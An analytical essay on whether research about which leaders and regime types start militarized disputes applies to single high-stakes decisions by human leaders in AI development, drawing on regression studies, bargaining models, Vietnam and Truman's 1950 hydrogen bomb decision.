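# Single decisions by leaders in AI development, and whether research on who starts wars applies to them

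## What research has found about leaders who start conflicts

Political scientists disagree about how much individual leaders matter for war. Most explanations rest on conditions that no single person controls, such as the balance of power, alliances, trade, or whether a country is a democracy. Newer research, which grew quickly once scholars had compiled biographical records on thousands of heads of government, treats leaders and the insiders around them as causes in their own right. Its main finding is that some leaders, and some kinds of dictatorship, start military conflicts more often than others.

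That finding seems to apply poorly to most of AI development, because companies build AI systems in small steps, such as adding chips or data or doing another training run, and hardly any of these steps resembles an order to attack. It may apply better to decision points, which are choices made at a specific time that one person or a small group can make or refuse, and that change the course of AI development. A president could launch a state project to build advanced AI, or take control of a company that builds it. A chief executive could release a system that the company's own staff believe to be dangerous, and a government could bomb a rival's data centers. Whether research on war applies to these choices depends on what researchers have established about war, and how firmly.

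### What the studies count

Full-scale wars are too rare for much statistical work, so most researchers count militarized disputes instead. These are episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and they usually end short of war. The standard list comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to catalogue conflict between states.

In most of this work, the initiator is the first state to threaten or use force in a dispute, whether or not it is to blame. A government that expects an attack may strike first and be recorded as the initiator. Some researchers therefore repeat their tests, counting only states that were trying to change the status quo by force.

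Each observation in this research covers one state's behavior towards another in a single year, which researchers call a directed dyad-year. Iraq and Iran in 1980, for example, supply two observations, one for Iraq's behavior towards Iran and one for Iran's behavior towards Iraq. Researchers code an observation as 1 if the first state started a new dispute with the other that year, and 0 if it did not. Half a century of data on most pairs of countries contains several hundred thousand observations, nearly all of them zeros.

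To relate those zeros and ones to the kind of government, the usual tool is logistic regression, or logit:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that the state starts a dispute with that particular country in that year, and the x's are features such as regime type, military strength and a shared border. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁, which is the odds ratio. When p is tiny, as it is in this research, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the chances. If a democracy had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a dispute with some country in some year, an odds ratio of 2 would mean a chance of about two in 1,000 for the other regime type.

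### Four kinds of dictatorship

For a long time, researchers mostly compared democracies with all other regimes. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) argued that this hid large differences among dictatorships. She sorted them into four types, based on whether insiders can restrain or remove the leader and whether civilians or military officers run the regime.

- A **machine** is a civilian dictatorship whose leader answers to other party or regime insiders.
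- A **junta** also has insiders who can restrain the leader, but they are officers.
- A **boss** is a civilian dictator whom no group of insiders can reliably punish.
- A **strongman** is a dictator with a military background who has escaped that kind of control as well.

Boss and strongman regimes are both personalist. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016), a later test of the claims about military rule, classifies Uganda under Idi Amin and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi as strongman regimes. Brazil's military government of 1964–1984 counts as a junta, and communist Hungary as a machine. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is the usual example of a boss regime.

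Classifying regimes this way takes judgment, and Weeks tried to make it more systematic with an index. She built it from eight yes-or-no questions in data that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had gathered on dictatorships, such as whether access to high office depends on the leader's personal favor and whether he controls the security forces himself. A regime with more yes answers counts as more personalist.

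Weeks then ran a directed-dyad logit on disputes from 1946 to 1999, with 766,272 observations in the full model. Compared with democracies, bosses had about 1.9 times the odds of starting a dispute (coefficient 0.649) and strongmen about 2.3 times (0.832). The odds for machines were roughly a third lower than for democracies (−0.459, an odds ratio of 0.63). Weeks concludes more cautiously that civilian regimes with powerful elite audiences are no more belligerent overall than democracies. Even this weaker claim is evidence against the view that only voters restrain leaders, since party elites who can remove a leader may restrain him just as well.

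Those figures come from comparing countries with one another, so a lasting feature of Libya that made it prone to conflict, such as its location, could be mistaken for an effect of Gaddafi's regime. Fixed effects address this by comparing each case only with itself in other years. In Weeks's fixed-effects model, the coefficient falls to 0.321 for bosses and 0.287 for strongmen, equivalent to odds ratios of about 1.4 and 1.3. The strongman coefficient is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

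Fixed effects are a harsh test because they discard a good deal of real information. Cases in which the regime never changed contribute nothing to the estimated effect of regime change, which makes the estimates noisier. Still, Weeks's own numbers support a claim closer to "a third more likely" than to "twice as likely."

### Selection and accountability

Why would personalist dictators start more disputes? Weeks gives two reasons, and it pays to keep them apart.

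Accountability, the likelihood that a leader will personally be punished for a decision that fails, gets most of the attention. In a machine, the leader's colleagues can remove him. They stand to lose from a failed war, so they have reason to punish him for starting one, and he knows this beforehand. Colleagues in a junta have the same power, but Weeks argues that officers' background and training make them readier than civilians to see the status quo as threatening and force as effective. Under a boss or a strongman, nobody is in a position to punish the leader.

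The other reason is selection, meaning that a route to power tends to bring a certain kind of person to office. Weeks argues that personalist regimes tend to be led by violent and ambitious men, because such men are able to seize a state and then strip everyone around them of power. On this account, the dictator would be dangerous even if others could remove him from office.

Both reasons fit into a standard model that treats war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost State A c_A and State B c_B. State A should accept any share of at least p − c_A, and State B should be willing to concede any share up to p + c_B. Every settlement between those limits is better than war for both sides, and the range is c_A + c_B wide. If p is 0.6, c_A is 0.2 and c_B is 0.1, any settlement that gives State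 A between 0.4 and 0.7 leaves both states better off than fighting.

If A's leader is replaced by one who feels only a quarter of the cost, the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.7. *Leaders and War* (Williams, 2026) describes hawkish leaders as tolerating the costs of war better or expecting more from it, so they prefer fewer settlements to fighting. Weak accountability narrows the range because other people bear the cost, and selection narrows it when the person who reaches office minds the cost less. The range doesn't vanish in either case, so having a reckless leader isn't enough to cause war. But the smaller range leaves less margin for error, and a misjudgment of the other side's strength can now leave no deal that both sides would take, where a wider range would still have left one.

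Weeks's regressions cannot separate the effect of how leaders are selected from the effect of how accountable they are, because bosses differ from other leaders in both. The distinction matters a good deal for AI, since accountability depends on the position a leader holds and selection depends on how the leader reached it. Accountability also varies among positions outside government. A company's board cannot remove a founder who holds most of the votes, but it can remove a hired chief executive. Raising capital and winning elections surely select for some traits, perhaps even a taste for risk, but they do not select leaders in the way a violent struggle for control of a state does. Evidence that coups and purges bring dangerous men to power therefore gives little reason to think that venture capital does.

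In 2010 the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued that harsh punishment can make a leader more warlike. As Kim summarizes the argument, military dictators and monarchs tend to face death or prison after losing power, so they cling to office more desperately and find it harder to make the concessions that peace requires. This argument and Weeks's claim can both be true, because a leader is careful when insiders will punish him for a failed war but has a reason to gamble when insiders or enemies will kill him whenever he looks weak. The effect of punishment on a leader therefore depends on whether he would be punished for starting the fight or for backing down from it.

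Kim's results go against part of the Debs and Goemans account. Monarchies are the most peaceful regimes in his data, though Debs and Goemans wrote about involvement in wars, not who starts them.

### What leaders bring with them

Regime type is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish between leaders who governed under the same kind of system. A second group of studies looks at the leaders themselves.

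Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004 to test whether military experience predicts who starts disputes and wars. They found that it does, and that the leaders most likely to start them had served in the military but had never seen combat. Former rebels were also unusually likely to do so, and studies have linked a rebel background to seeking nuclear weapons as well.

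A plausible explanation for the combat result is that people in military service learn to see force as a normal instrument, and some of those who fight then learn how much harm it does. Former rebels are a purer case of selection. They once took a very large personal risk for a political aim, and the data include only those who succeeded, because the others never became heads of government.

Kim reads the 2014 result as support for Weeks's assumption that a military background makes leaders readier to use force. That reading is partly fair, but if combat experience cancels part of the effect, a junta's readiness to use force also depends on whether its officers have seen combat.

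The effect of a leader's traits also depends on the institution. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz and Stam examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders are in general more likely both to start disputes and to escalate them. In personalist regimes, however, the relative risk falls as the dictator ages. Age has the largest effect in regimes that are neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic. A finding about what kind of person starts conflicts between states may therefore not hold for companies.

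In 2020, the political scientists Jeff Carter and Charles Smith published the most ambitious attempt to put all of this on one scale, a measure of each leader's willingness to use force. Nobody can observe hawkishness directly, so they estimated it from things that go along with it, such as military service, career history, political orientation and signs of personality. They used Bayesian item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers a hidden trait from a set of visible answers, much as examiners infer ability from right and wrong ones. As Williams explains, the model starts with every leader at zero except two anchors, Hitler at +1 and the Dalai Lama at −1. It then adjusts all the scores based on each leader's observed characteristics and gives each score a margin of error.

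Most of the scores are sensible, but a few are strange. Hitler, Mussolini, Franco and Tojo are all near the hawkish end, and Neville Chamberlain is close to −0.5. Franklin Roosevelt scores as slightly more dovish than Chamberlain. Jimmy Carter is on the hawkish side of zero, while Bill Clinton, who bombed Iraq in 1998 and Yugoslavia in 1999, has the lowest score of all, −0.74. Georgios Kondylis of Greece has the highest, nearly +2. A scale like this can be informative about groups of leaders, but it is a bad guide to any individual leader.

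Williams tested whether leaders' hawkishness predicts who starts conflicts. His design is simpler than Weeks's, which used pairs of states. Each observation is one leader in one year, from 1875 to 2004, and the outcome is whether that leader started at least one international conflict that year. He controlled for the number of neighbors by land and sea, major-power status, and the time since the country last started a conflict. With these controls, the chance of starting a conflict in a given year rises from about 3% for the most dovish leader to about 6% for the most hawkish.

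That doubling is the difference between Clinton and Kondylis, and hardly any real change of government spans that distance. Williams himself titles the chart "The modest impact of hawk bias on conflict." A plurality of leaders cluster around −0.5, and only 42% score above zero. The rounded endpoints imply that replacing a leader at −0.5 with one at +0.5 would raise the yearly chance from about 3.2% to about 4.1%.

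However, the yearly risks add up. If each year were independent, a leader with a 3% yearly risk would have a 22% chance of starting at least one conflict over eight years, and a leader with a 6% yearly risk would have a 39% chance. The relationship is also probably stronger than it looks, because random errors in measuring a cause tend to pull its estimated effect towards zero, and Williams's model uses only the central estimate of each leader's score. Overall, the effect is real but moderate, large enough to matter when choosing a leader but too small to help predict what a given leader will do this year.

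### Do threatened countries get dangerous governments?

A state with a hostile neighbor builds a large army, which is then well placed to take over the government. Such a state also gets into more disputes, whoever governs it. Kim argues that hostile neighbors, rather than military rule itself, explain all of military regimes' reputation for aggression.

Kim has evidence for each step in his argument. Juntas are about three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rivalry as in countries with no rivalry, if rivals are identified by their record of repeated disputes. They are about twice as likely if rivals are identified by how leaders perceived each other. No other kind of dictatorship shows this pattern. He then reran the test of who starts disputes on 849,862 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 2000, adding controls one at a time. The table gives his coefficients converted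 into odds ratios, with democracies at 1.

| Regime | Basic model | With territorial rivalries | With a separate baseline for each pair of states | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the basic model, juntas start more disputes than machines, as Weeks found. Adding territorial rivalries to the model shrinks the gap between their coefficients by about two fifths, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Giving each pair of states its own baseline level of hostility changes the result more. Juntas then start fewer disputes than machines, with or without the rivalries in the model, although that difference is not statistically significant either.

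A defender of Weeks could reasonably object to Kim's control for rivalries. One of his two measures defines a rivalry by at least three disputes over the same issues, so controlling for it partly controls for what he is trying to explain. If generals start the quarrels that become rivalries, the control removes a real effect of military rule. Kim concedes that this could happen and that his analysis treats rivalries as given.

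Kim's best answer is a different test, which separates disputes about territory from all others and leaves rivalries out of the model. He found that juntas start more disputes than machines only when the dispute is about territory. If officers simply liked using force, they would presumably start more disputes over other issues too. On the evidence here, Kim's argument is the stronger one, and the claim that military rule itself causes aggression is poorly supported.

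By contrast, bosses (civilian personalist dictators) start the most disputes under every specification in the table, and the extra controls widen the gap. Kim estimates that they start disputes at about three times the rate of democracies and about six times that of monarchies. When he counts disputes per country instead of per pair of states, their rate is still the highest, but only about 1.5 to 1.7 times that of democracies. Their higher rate is also clear in disputes that are not about territory, which would presumably include a dispute between states over AI.

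Kim's figures fit less well with another of Weeks's results. Machines had lower odds of starting conflicts than democracies in her data, but higher odds in his. Some of the difference is probably due to how regimes are classified. Kim counts regimes with both a strong party and a personalist leader as machines, while Weeks's theory would predict that some of them behave like bosses. Kim avoided Weeks's classification because it leaves about 30% of autocratic country-years in a residual category. Whether constrained dictators are as safe as democrats therefore depends on how "constrained" is defined, but unconstrained civilian dictators appear more dangerous than either group regardless of the definition.

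### Other doubts about the evidence

Leaders, like regimes, are not randomly assigned. Voters, parties and juntas choose them, and may choose hawks because they expect a conflict. Carter and Smith advise against using their scores to predict how wars end, since countries already at war may turn to hawks. Using the scores only to predict how conflicts begin reduces this problem, but a country may still have chosen a hawk in anticipation of a conflict. Fixed effects do not solve this either, because they remove only the permanent characteristics of a country, and a rising threat changes over time.

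The political scientist Bear Braumoeller raises a deeper version of the doubt. As Williams relates it, Braumoeller thinks that reparations and the Depression had opened the way in Germany for a militarist regime under someone, and that plenty of others were waiting if Hitler had failed. Hitler may have been enough to cause the Second World War without being necessary for it. Regressions on leaders' traits can't settle a claim like that about a single case, but they can test whether knowing the leader improves predictions across many cases, and it does, a little. Williams says that his own analysis is consistent with the idea that leaders matter for war but does not prove it.

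These studies also count many trivial incidents. A border guard's warning shots can be a militarized dispute, and the head of government may not hear about them until the next morning. If the results depended on such incidents, they would not support theories about leaders' choices. Kim repeated his analysis on disputes in which a state actually used force, and then on a separate list of international crises that leaves out accidental and unauthorized clashes. His main findings held in both, so trivial incidents don't explain them, though most of the cases still fall well short of a deliberate decision for war.

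The data are also old. Weeks's disputes end in 1999, Kim's end in 2000, and the records of leaders' backgrounds end in 2004. Williams partly updates this work by testing the Carter and Smith scores against a catalogue of conflict events published in 2024, but he covers the same leaders as before. The catalogue dates each event to the day, so in a year when power changed hands, he can assign a conflict to the leader who was in office when it began. None of these samples includes Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the obvious recent case of a personalist ruler starting a major war.

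The data also exclude everyone who has never governed a country. Each leader studied commanded armed forces and faced other states that could retaliate, and the outcome measured was always some threat or use of force. That group would include a president who orders a strike on a data center, but not a chief executive deciding whether to release a model. Because the statistics cover nobody like the chief executive, any inference about him has to rely on the mechanisms behind the findings, above all accountability.

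## When an AI decision resembles a decision for war

Accountability can only restrain someone who is making a decision, and AI development involves few obvious decisions by a single leader. AI systems improve because managers approve training runs, recruiters hire engineers, finance departments sign leases for data centers, and researchers try many ideas and keep the few that work. No president makes these choices, and a chief executive hears about only a small fraction of them. If a reckless ruler replaced a careful one, nearly all of this work would go on as before, so his risk appetite (his willingness to accept a chance of serious loss for a chance of gain) would have little effect.

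The objection resembles an older view that larger forces overwhelm the influence of individual leaders. Byman and Pollack described and rejected that view in 2001. AI looks like an especially good case for it because commercial competition adds another pressure that no leader controls.

The best reply separates what people learn from what they do with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to use a dangerous technology first. Each state's knowledge grows gradually and partly by luck, but in every period each state also chooses whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. A state that goes ahead can use the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker and safer one. A disaster harms both states.

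That model assumes that knowledge accumulates gradually while use begins with a choice. Real companies also release products in small increments, so whether the objection succeeds depends on how much of the danger comes from the large choices.

### How much risk passes through one person

Suppose, for example, that developing an AI system takes ten steps, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If a reckless person is in charge of one step and doubles its risk to 2%, the total rises only to 10.5%. Doubling is roughly the gap between civilian personalist dictators and democracies in the studies of who starts disputes.

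Suppose instead that nine of the steps carry a risk of 0.1% each and the remaining step carries 9%. The total risk is 9.8%, almost the same as before. But if the reckless person controls the 9% step and doubles its risk, the total rises to 18.7%. The objection from gradual development therefore holds when risk is spread evenly across the steps, but not when it is concentrated in one of them.

However, if one person influences all ten of the equal steps and doubles the risk of each, the total reaches 18.3%, nearly as high as in the concentrated case. A chief executive could do this without making a dramatic decision, for example by cutting the time his staff have for testing at every stage. The important quantity is how much of the total risk depends on the leader's choices, whether in one step or in ten. Large single decisions deserve attention because they are where it is easiest to see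 that much of the risk depends on one person.

A leader may fully control his own organization's decision but have very little control over the danger, because a rival may take the step he refuses. The example also assumes that nobody else takes it, in which case refusing the 9% step would cut the total risk from 9.8% to 0.9%. If there is an 80% chance that a rival takes the same step at the same risk, refusing it cuts the total only to 8.0%.

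### Six tests

Nobody can measure these percentages for real AI decisions, so judging a decision requires rougher signs. An AI decision resembles a decision for war to the extent that it passes six tests:

1. The choice has a date.
2. One person can order it or stop it.
3. Another person in the same office might have chosen otherwise.
4. The decider knows beforehand that there is a chance of disaster.
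5. The choice is hard to reverse.
6. The decider can escape the cost of failure.

A choice with no date and nobody in control is not a decision point. If anyone holding the office would have chosen the same way, there is a decision point, but the leader's character does not matter. The other tests concern whether differences in risk appetite and accountability are likely to do lasting damage.

A leader's traits matter only when there is an occasion to act on them. In *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review of a book on leaders by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, Serwer (2016) notes that risk-prone leaders do not always find a reason to fight, while circumstances can push a more cautious leader such as Woodrow Wilson towards war. The date of a decision is useful because it identifies such an occasion and shows who was in office. But every training run begins on some date,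 so a date alone proves little. It is stronger evidence when the people involved knew beforehand that they had a choice to make.

Even if only the chief executive can order a release, several other people may be able to block it. His recklessness then matters only if all of them let the release go ahead. A leader who can both order a step and override objections to it has the kind of control that a personalist dictator has over an attack.

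A leader's appetite for risk can also affect a decision only if he knows about the risk. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations later proved flawed, but the physicists were still worried when they carried out the first test in 1945. They knowingly accepted a chance of disaster, even though the danger turned out not to exist. An AI decision likewise involves a known risk if the leader has received and understood a serious warning, even without an agreed probability.

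Either option may be the risky one. Serwer repeats the book's example of José Figueres Ferrer, a Costa Rican president who had attributes the authors associate with risk-taking and who gambled by abolishing his country's army. A leader with the same appetite for risk might halt an AI project while a hostile rival continued. The six tests identify decisions in which it matters who the leader is, but they don't show which option that leader will choose.

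The harder a choice is to reverse, the harder it is for a successor to correct. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Stafford and colleagues point out that thieves who steal a cyberweapon's code have the weapon itself, while those who steal the design of a physical weapon may still lack the materials or the factory to build it.

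### Would someone else have chosen differently?

The hardest test to apply is whether another person in the same office would have made the same decision, because nobody can watch that other person choose. The usual term for this problem, "actor dispensability," comes from Fred Greenstein's *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967). Greenstein explained that, strictly speaking, the term refers to the actor's personal characteristics. Somebody has to sign the order, but if any likely occupant of the office would have signed it, the signer's personality doesn't help explain the decision. Greenstein's rough check was to imagine how other available people would have behaved in comparable circumstances.

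The word "available" matters because nearly any decision looks personal if the imagined substitute is a pacifist. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* describes a stricter method from its author's earlier study of turning points in America's rise to global leadership, which replaced each president with his most plausible contender. For an AI company, the equivalent would be the person the board would otherwise have appointed.

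Stephen Dyson, a political scientist who builds on Greenstein's work, argues that leaders are interchangeable in routine decisions, which leave little room for personality. They are also interchangeable in emergencies, because everyone runs for the door when "the room is on fire," a phrase he borrows from Robert Jervis. He argues that leaders differ between these extremes, when several options look reasonable.

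Many AI decisions should fall in that middle range. Greenstein thought that personality matters more when an issue is vague, remote and abstract and its consequences are hard to assess. A warning that a new AI system might cause a catastrophe fits that description well. Intense rivalry makes personality matter less. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, which includes no individual leaders, a state that is behind but can still win cuts corners when the two sides are hostile enough. If a real race became that desperate, replacing the person in charge might change little.

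Jervis's doubts about how much anyone can prove here carry particular weight because he had spent decades arguing that leaders' perceptions matter. One of his examples was that Winston Churchill sounded the alarm about Germany soon after Hitler took power, while Neville Chamberlain did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939. Yet in a 2013 article, *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, Jervis argued against his own position. He reviewed the American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that one cannot clearly infer that the differences between them explain much of the course of US foreign policy, according to Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo's summary in Gavin's roundtable *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

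Vietnam shows why the inference is difficult. Jervis had asked in earlier work whether John F. Kennedy would have ordered combat troops into the country as Lyndon Johnson did in 1965. Betts (1983), in *Misadventure Revisited*, doubts that Kennedy was planning to leave, since he kept increasing aid and the number of military advisers until his death. But that doesn't show what he would have done in 1965. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, two reviewers point out that Johnson faced different choices that year than Kennedy had two years earlier. Comparing the two men therefore also means comparing two different situations.

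Recorded disagreement is better evidence than imagining what someone else would have done, especially if the person who disagreed could plausibly have held the office and had the same information. But it can still mislead, because an adviser who objects in a memo might give the order if he had to answer for the result. According to Gelb and Betts (1979), in *The Irony of Vietnam*, nearly all the doubters inside the government supported the critical decisions on aid, troops and bombing, and argued mostly over details. Passing this test can therefore show only that another person might realistically have chosen differently.

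But Greenstein also warned that taking the situation as given at a single moment understates a leader's influence, because the leader may have helped create it. For example, a founder who has spent years hiring people who share his enthusiasm for speed may face a decision that looks obvious to everyone in the room.

### Who pays for a failure

A second invented example shows why it matters whether the decider can escape the cost. A leader is considering a gamble with a chance p of success. Success brings a gain of B, and failure causes a loss of C. The leader enjoys the whole gain but bears only a share s of the loss. If he weighs only his own gains and losses, he acts when

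pB > (1 − p)sC

which is the same as requiring p to exceed sC / (B + sC).

Suppose success brings a leader a gain of 1 (B = 1) and failure causes a total loss of 3 (C = 3). A leader who bears the full loss (s = 1) needs a 0.75 chance of success before he acts. One who bears a fifth of it (s = 0.2) needs only about 0.38. At even odds, the second leader goes ahead because he expects to gain 0.5 and lose 0.3. The expected loss to everyone, including him, is 1.5.

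Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that a decider takes more risk because part of the harm falls on others. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from risk compensation, in which people act more boldly because an action has become safer. Suppose safety research raises p from 0.7 to 0.8 in the example. A leader who bears the full loss now acts where he previously waited, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%. A risky decision alone is therefore not evidence that the decider expects to escape the consequences.

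The formula leaves out that leaders rarely receive the whole gain. If a leader gets a fifth of the gain as well as a fifth of the loss, his threshold returns to 0.75, because it depends on his share of the loss relative to his share of the gain. Shareholders have an advantage here because they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does to outsiders.

The formula also leaves out punishment for holding back. Suppose a leader who bears the full loss would also lose 1 by refusing to act, perhaps because his board would replace him for letting a competitor get ahead. His threshold then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so accountability makes him more reckless in this case.

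A leader who bears the full loss but minds it only a fifth as much has the same 0.38 threshold as one who bears a fifth of the loss. Because the decision alone doesn't show which kind of leader made it, the test uses facts about his position: who could dismiss him, whether he is legally liable, and whether he will still be in office when the damage appears.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the leader who made the decision, so in one sense he could not escape the consequences. But his own death would be a tiny share of the total loss, and a leader who counted only that share would accept far too much risk on everyone else's behalf. A leader who cared about other people would count more of the loss.

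### Wars that come by small steps

Countries sometimes enter wars through small, gradual decisions rather than the large, sudden ones assumed so far. In 1967 the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued that the United States had become trapped in Vietnam through "a series of small decisions," each of which seemed at the time to be the last one necessary. If he was right, at least one major war came about much as AI capability grows, and war and AI development differ less than they appear to.

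Some evidence supports his view. In July 1965 Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy reminded him that they had all had grave objections to sending large ground forces. Betts writes that the mission had nevertheless moved from guarding bases to active combat.

Gelb and Betts discuss Schlesinger's account at length and reject it. They accept that each commitment made the next harder to avoid, but they deny that presidents slid into the war without understanding what they were doing. Successive presidents thought they could not accept losing Vietnam to communism. Until the summer of 1965, they did about the minimum necessary at each stage to avoid losing it, usually without expecting to win. Gelb and Betts find only short periods of real optimism, such as 1957–59 and late 1967.

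The estimates that reached Johnson support them. Betts reports that in late 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately estimated that the war might require 600,000 American troops by 1967, and admitted that even this would not guarantee success. Two years later the generals told Johnson that the war would remain an indecisive "meat-grinder" at current troop levels. With 95,000 more troops it might last another three years, and with 195,000 more it might last two. Johnson authorized 55,000, which Betts describes as a partial step that avoided the hard choice.

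On this evidence, Gelb and Betts are more persuasive than Schlesinger, at least about the 1960s. The steps were small compared with the options available, but Johnson took many of the most important steps himself, after hearing the odds. Vietnam therefore fits the tests about dates, control and known danger well.

The Vietnam War is a weaker example of a decision that another person might have made differently. Gelb and Betts attribute the growing commitment to a conviction that six administrations, Congress and much of the public shared. They describe the presidents as brakemen who did less than their advisers said victory required. A different president might have found it easier to change how fast the commitment grew than whether it grew.

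Vietnam also shows how a leader can escape blame by postponing it. In a preface to the 2016 edition, Gelb writes that each president had the power to avoid losing the war and so pass it on to his successor. Withdrawal would have brought blame at once, whereas another modest escalation put it off. Presidents could never be certain of escaping it, and in March 1968 Johnson announced that he would not run for reelection. Gelb and Betts argue that frequent accountability encourages such choices because it makes democratic leaders favor near-term results over accepting a loss now to avoid a larger one later. They add that presidents with less to fear from voters would have been freer either to leave Vietnam or to escalate.

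Vietnam differs from ordinary AI development in whether one person could refuse each step, not in the size of the steps. Johnson could refuse each increase in troops, but no one person can refuse each increase in AI capability across a whole industry. Within a single company or government project, one person sometimes can. A chief executive who approves five releases in a row, each a little more dangerous than the last, over the same objections from staff, is in much the same position as Johnson, even if no single approval looks like an order to attack.

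## Truman's hydrogen bomb decision and the start of nuclear programs

President Harry Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 resembles decisions about AI more closely than Johnson's choices in Vietnam do. Truman had to decide whether to develop a dangerous technology when nobody knew how to make it work and a rival might build it anyway.

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Some scientists and members of Congress wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, which officials called the "Super" and which later became known as the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, so designers could enlarge the explosion almost without limit by adding more.

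### What Truman's advisers told him

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons program. It met on 29 and 30 October to consider an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, and all eight members present opposed it. They thought a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. But only building and firing a device would show whether a design worked, and it might take many tests.

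Six of the eight wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. They argued that its dangers far outweighed any military advantage, since the United States could use its large stock of atomic bombs to answer a Soviet Super with comparable effect. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. As an alternative, the committee recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and adapting those bombs for the battlefield.

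People often describe these scientists as opposing only a crash program. At the government's 1954 hearings on his security clearance, a lawyer reminded Oppenheimer that the majority had written that a super bomb should never be produced, and asked whether this opposed only a crash program. Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*. But he had just testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

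The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, then sent Truman a memorandum giving the views of its five members (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal and two others advised against developing the Super "at this time." Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons, and to develop the Super if that failed and the military agreed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

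All five nevertheless agreed on the main technical points. The weapon would probably take at least three years to develop, and the Soviets could probably develop one in about the same time. By 1956 it might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation. Perhaps ten such bombs might pollute the atmosphere dangerously. The commissioners also warned Truman that he had little time, because a congressional subcommittee had returned from the weapons laboratories eager for an immediate program and the full committee would probably act within weeks.

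### The order of 31 January 1950

Truman passed the question to a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. They recommended finding out whether the weapon was feasible and reviewing national strategy at the same time. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy paper that came out of the review, includes a passage from their recommendation. In it they asked whether a program to determine feasibility would prejudge the "more fundamental decisions" that would follow a successful test.

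Lilienthal still had objections when the three men took their report to Truman on 31 January. In historians' usual account, the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When told they could, he said the United States had no choice.

Truman's letter to Lilienthal of the same day, which one archive catalogs as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), was narrower than the decision's reputation suggests. In it, Truman directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department jointly. He added that he would announce publicly that the work was continuing. A later memorandum, Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, notes that he also ordered work on the means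 of delivering the bomb at the same time. Planning for aircraft to carry the bomb therefore began before anyone knew whether it could be built.

"Continuing" was accurate, because work on the hydrogen bomb predated Truman's order. According to the Nuclear Museum, an earlier conference of Manhattan Project scientists had judged a theoretical design workable on the whole. Progress from 1946 to 1949 was slow, mainly because nobody could work out how to study the reaction in a laboratory. Truman's order did not remove that obstacle. Seven months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. The design that worked emerged in 1951, and the first full test followed in November 1952, almost exactly three years after the commissioners had given three years as the probable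 minimum.

The order increased the effort behind the research and made it politically harder to stop. From March 1950, most of the Los Alamos staff worked six days a week. Because Truman had announced the decision publicly, any later president who halted the work would be seen as retreating. The physicist Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, had told Truman that a refusal would be "more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Truman had ordered only a feasibility study, which formally left the question of production open. But a government that has announced a weapon, assigned its best laboratory to it and planned the aircraft to carry it is unlikely to abandon the weapon after a successful test.

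### Would another president have refused?

Truman made the hydrogen bomb decision himself, on a known date, after receiving written warnings from the best-qualified people in the country. It is much harder to show that another president would have chosen differently.

Truman seems to have been a cautious leader. Virginia Magazine's *Fight or Flight* describes a Leader Risk Index that Stam and Horowitz built from about 50 indicators in their biographical data. The article's profile of Truman calls him "not particularly risky" and known for careful decisions, even when the results were bold. A cautious president's approval of the Super may suggest, but does not show, that nearly any president would have approved it.

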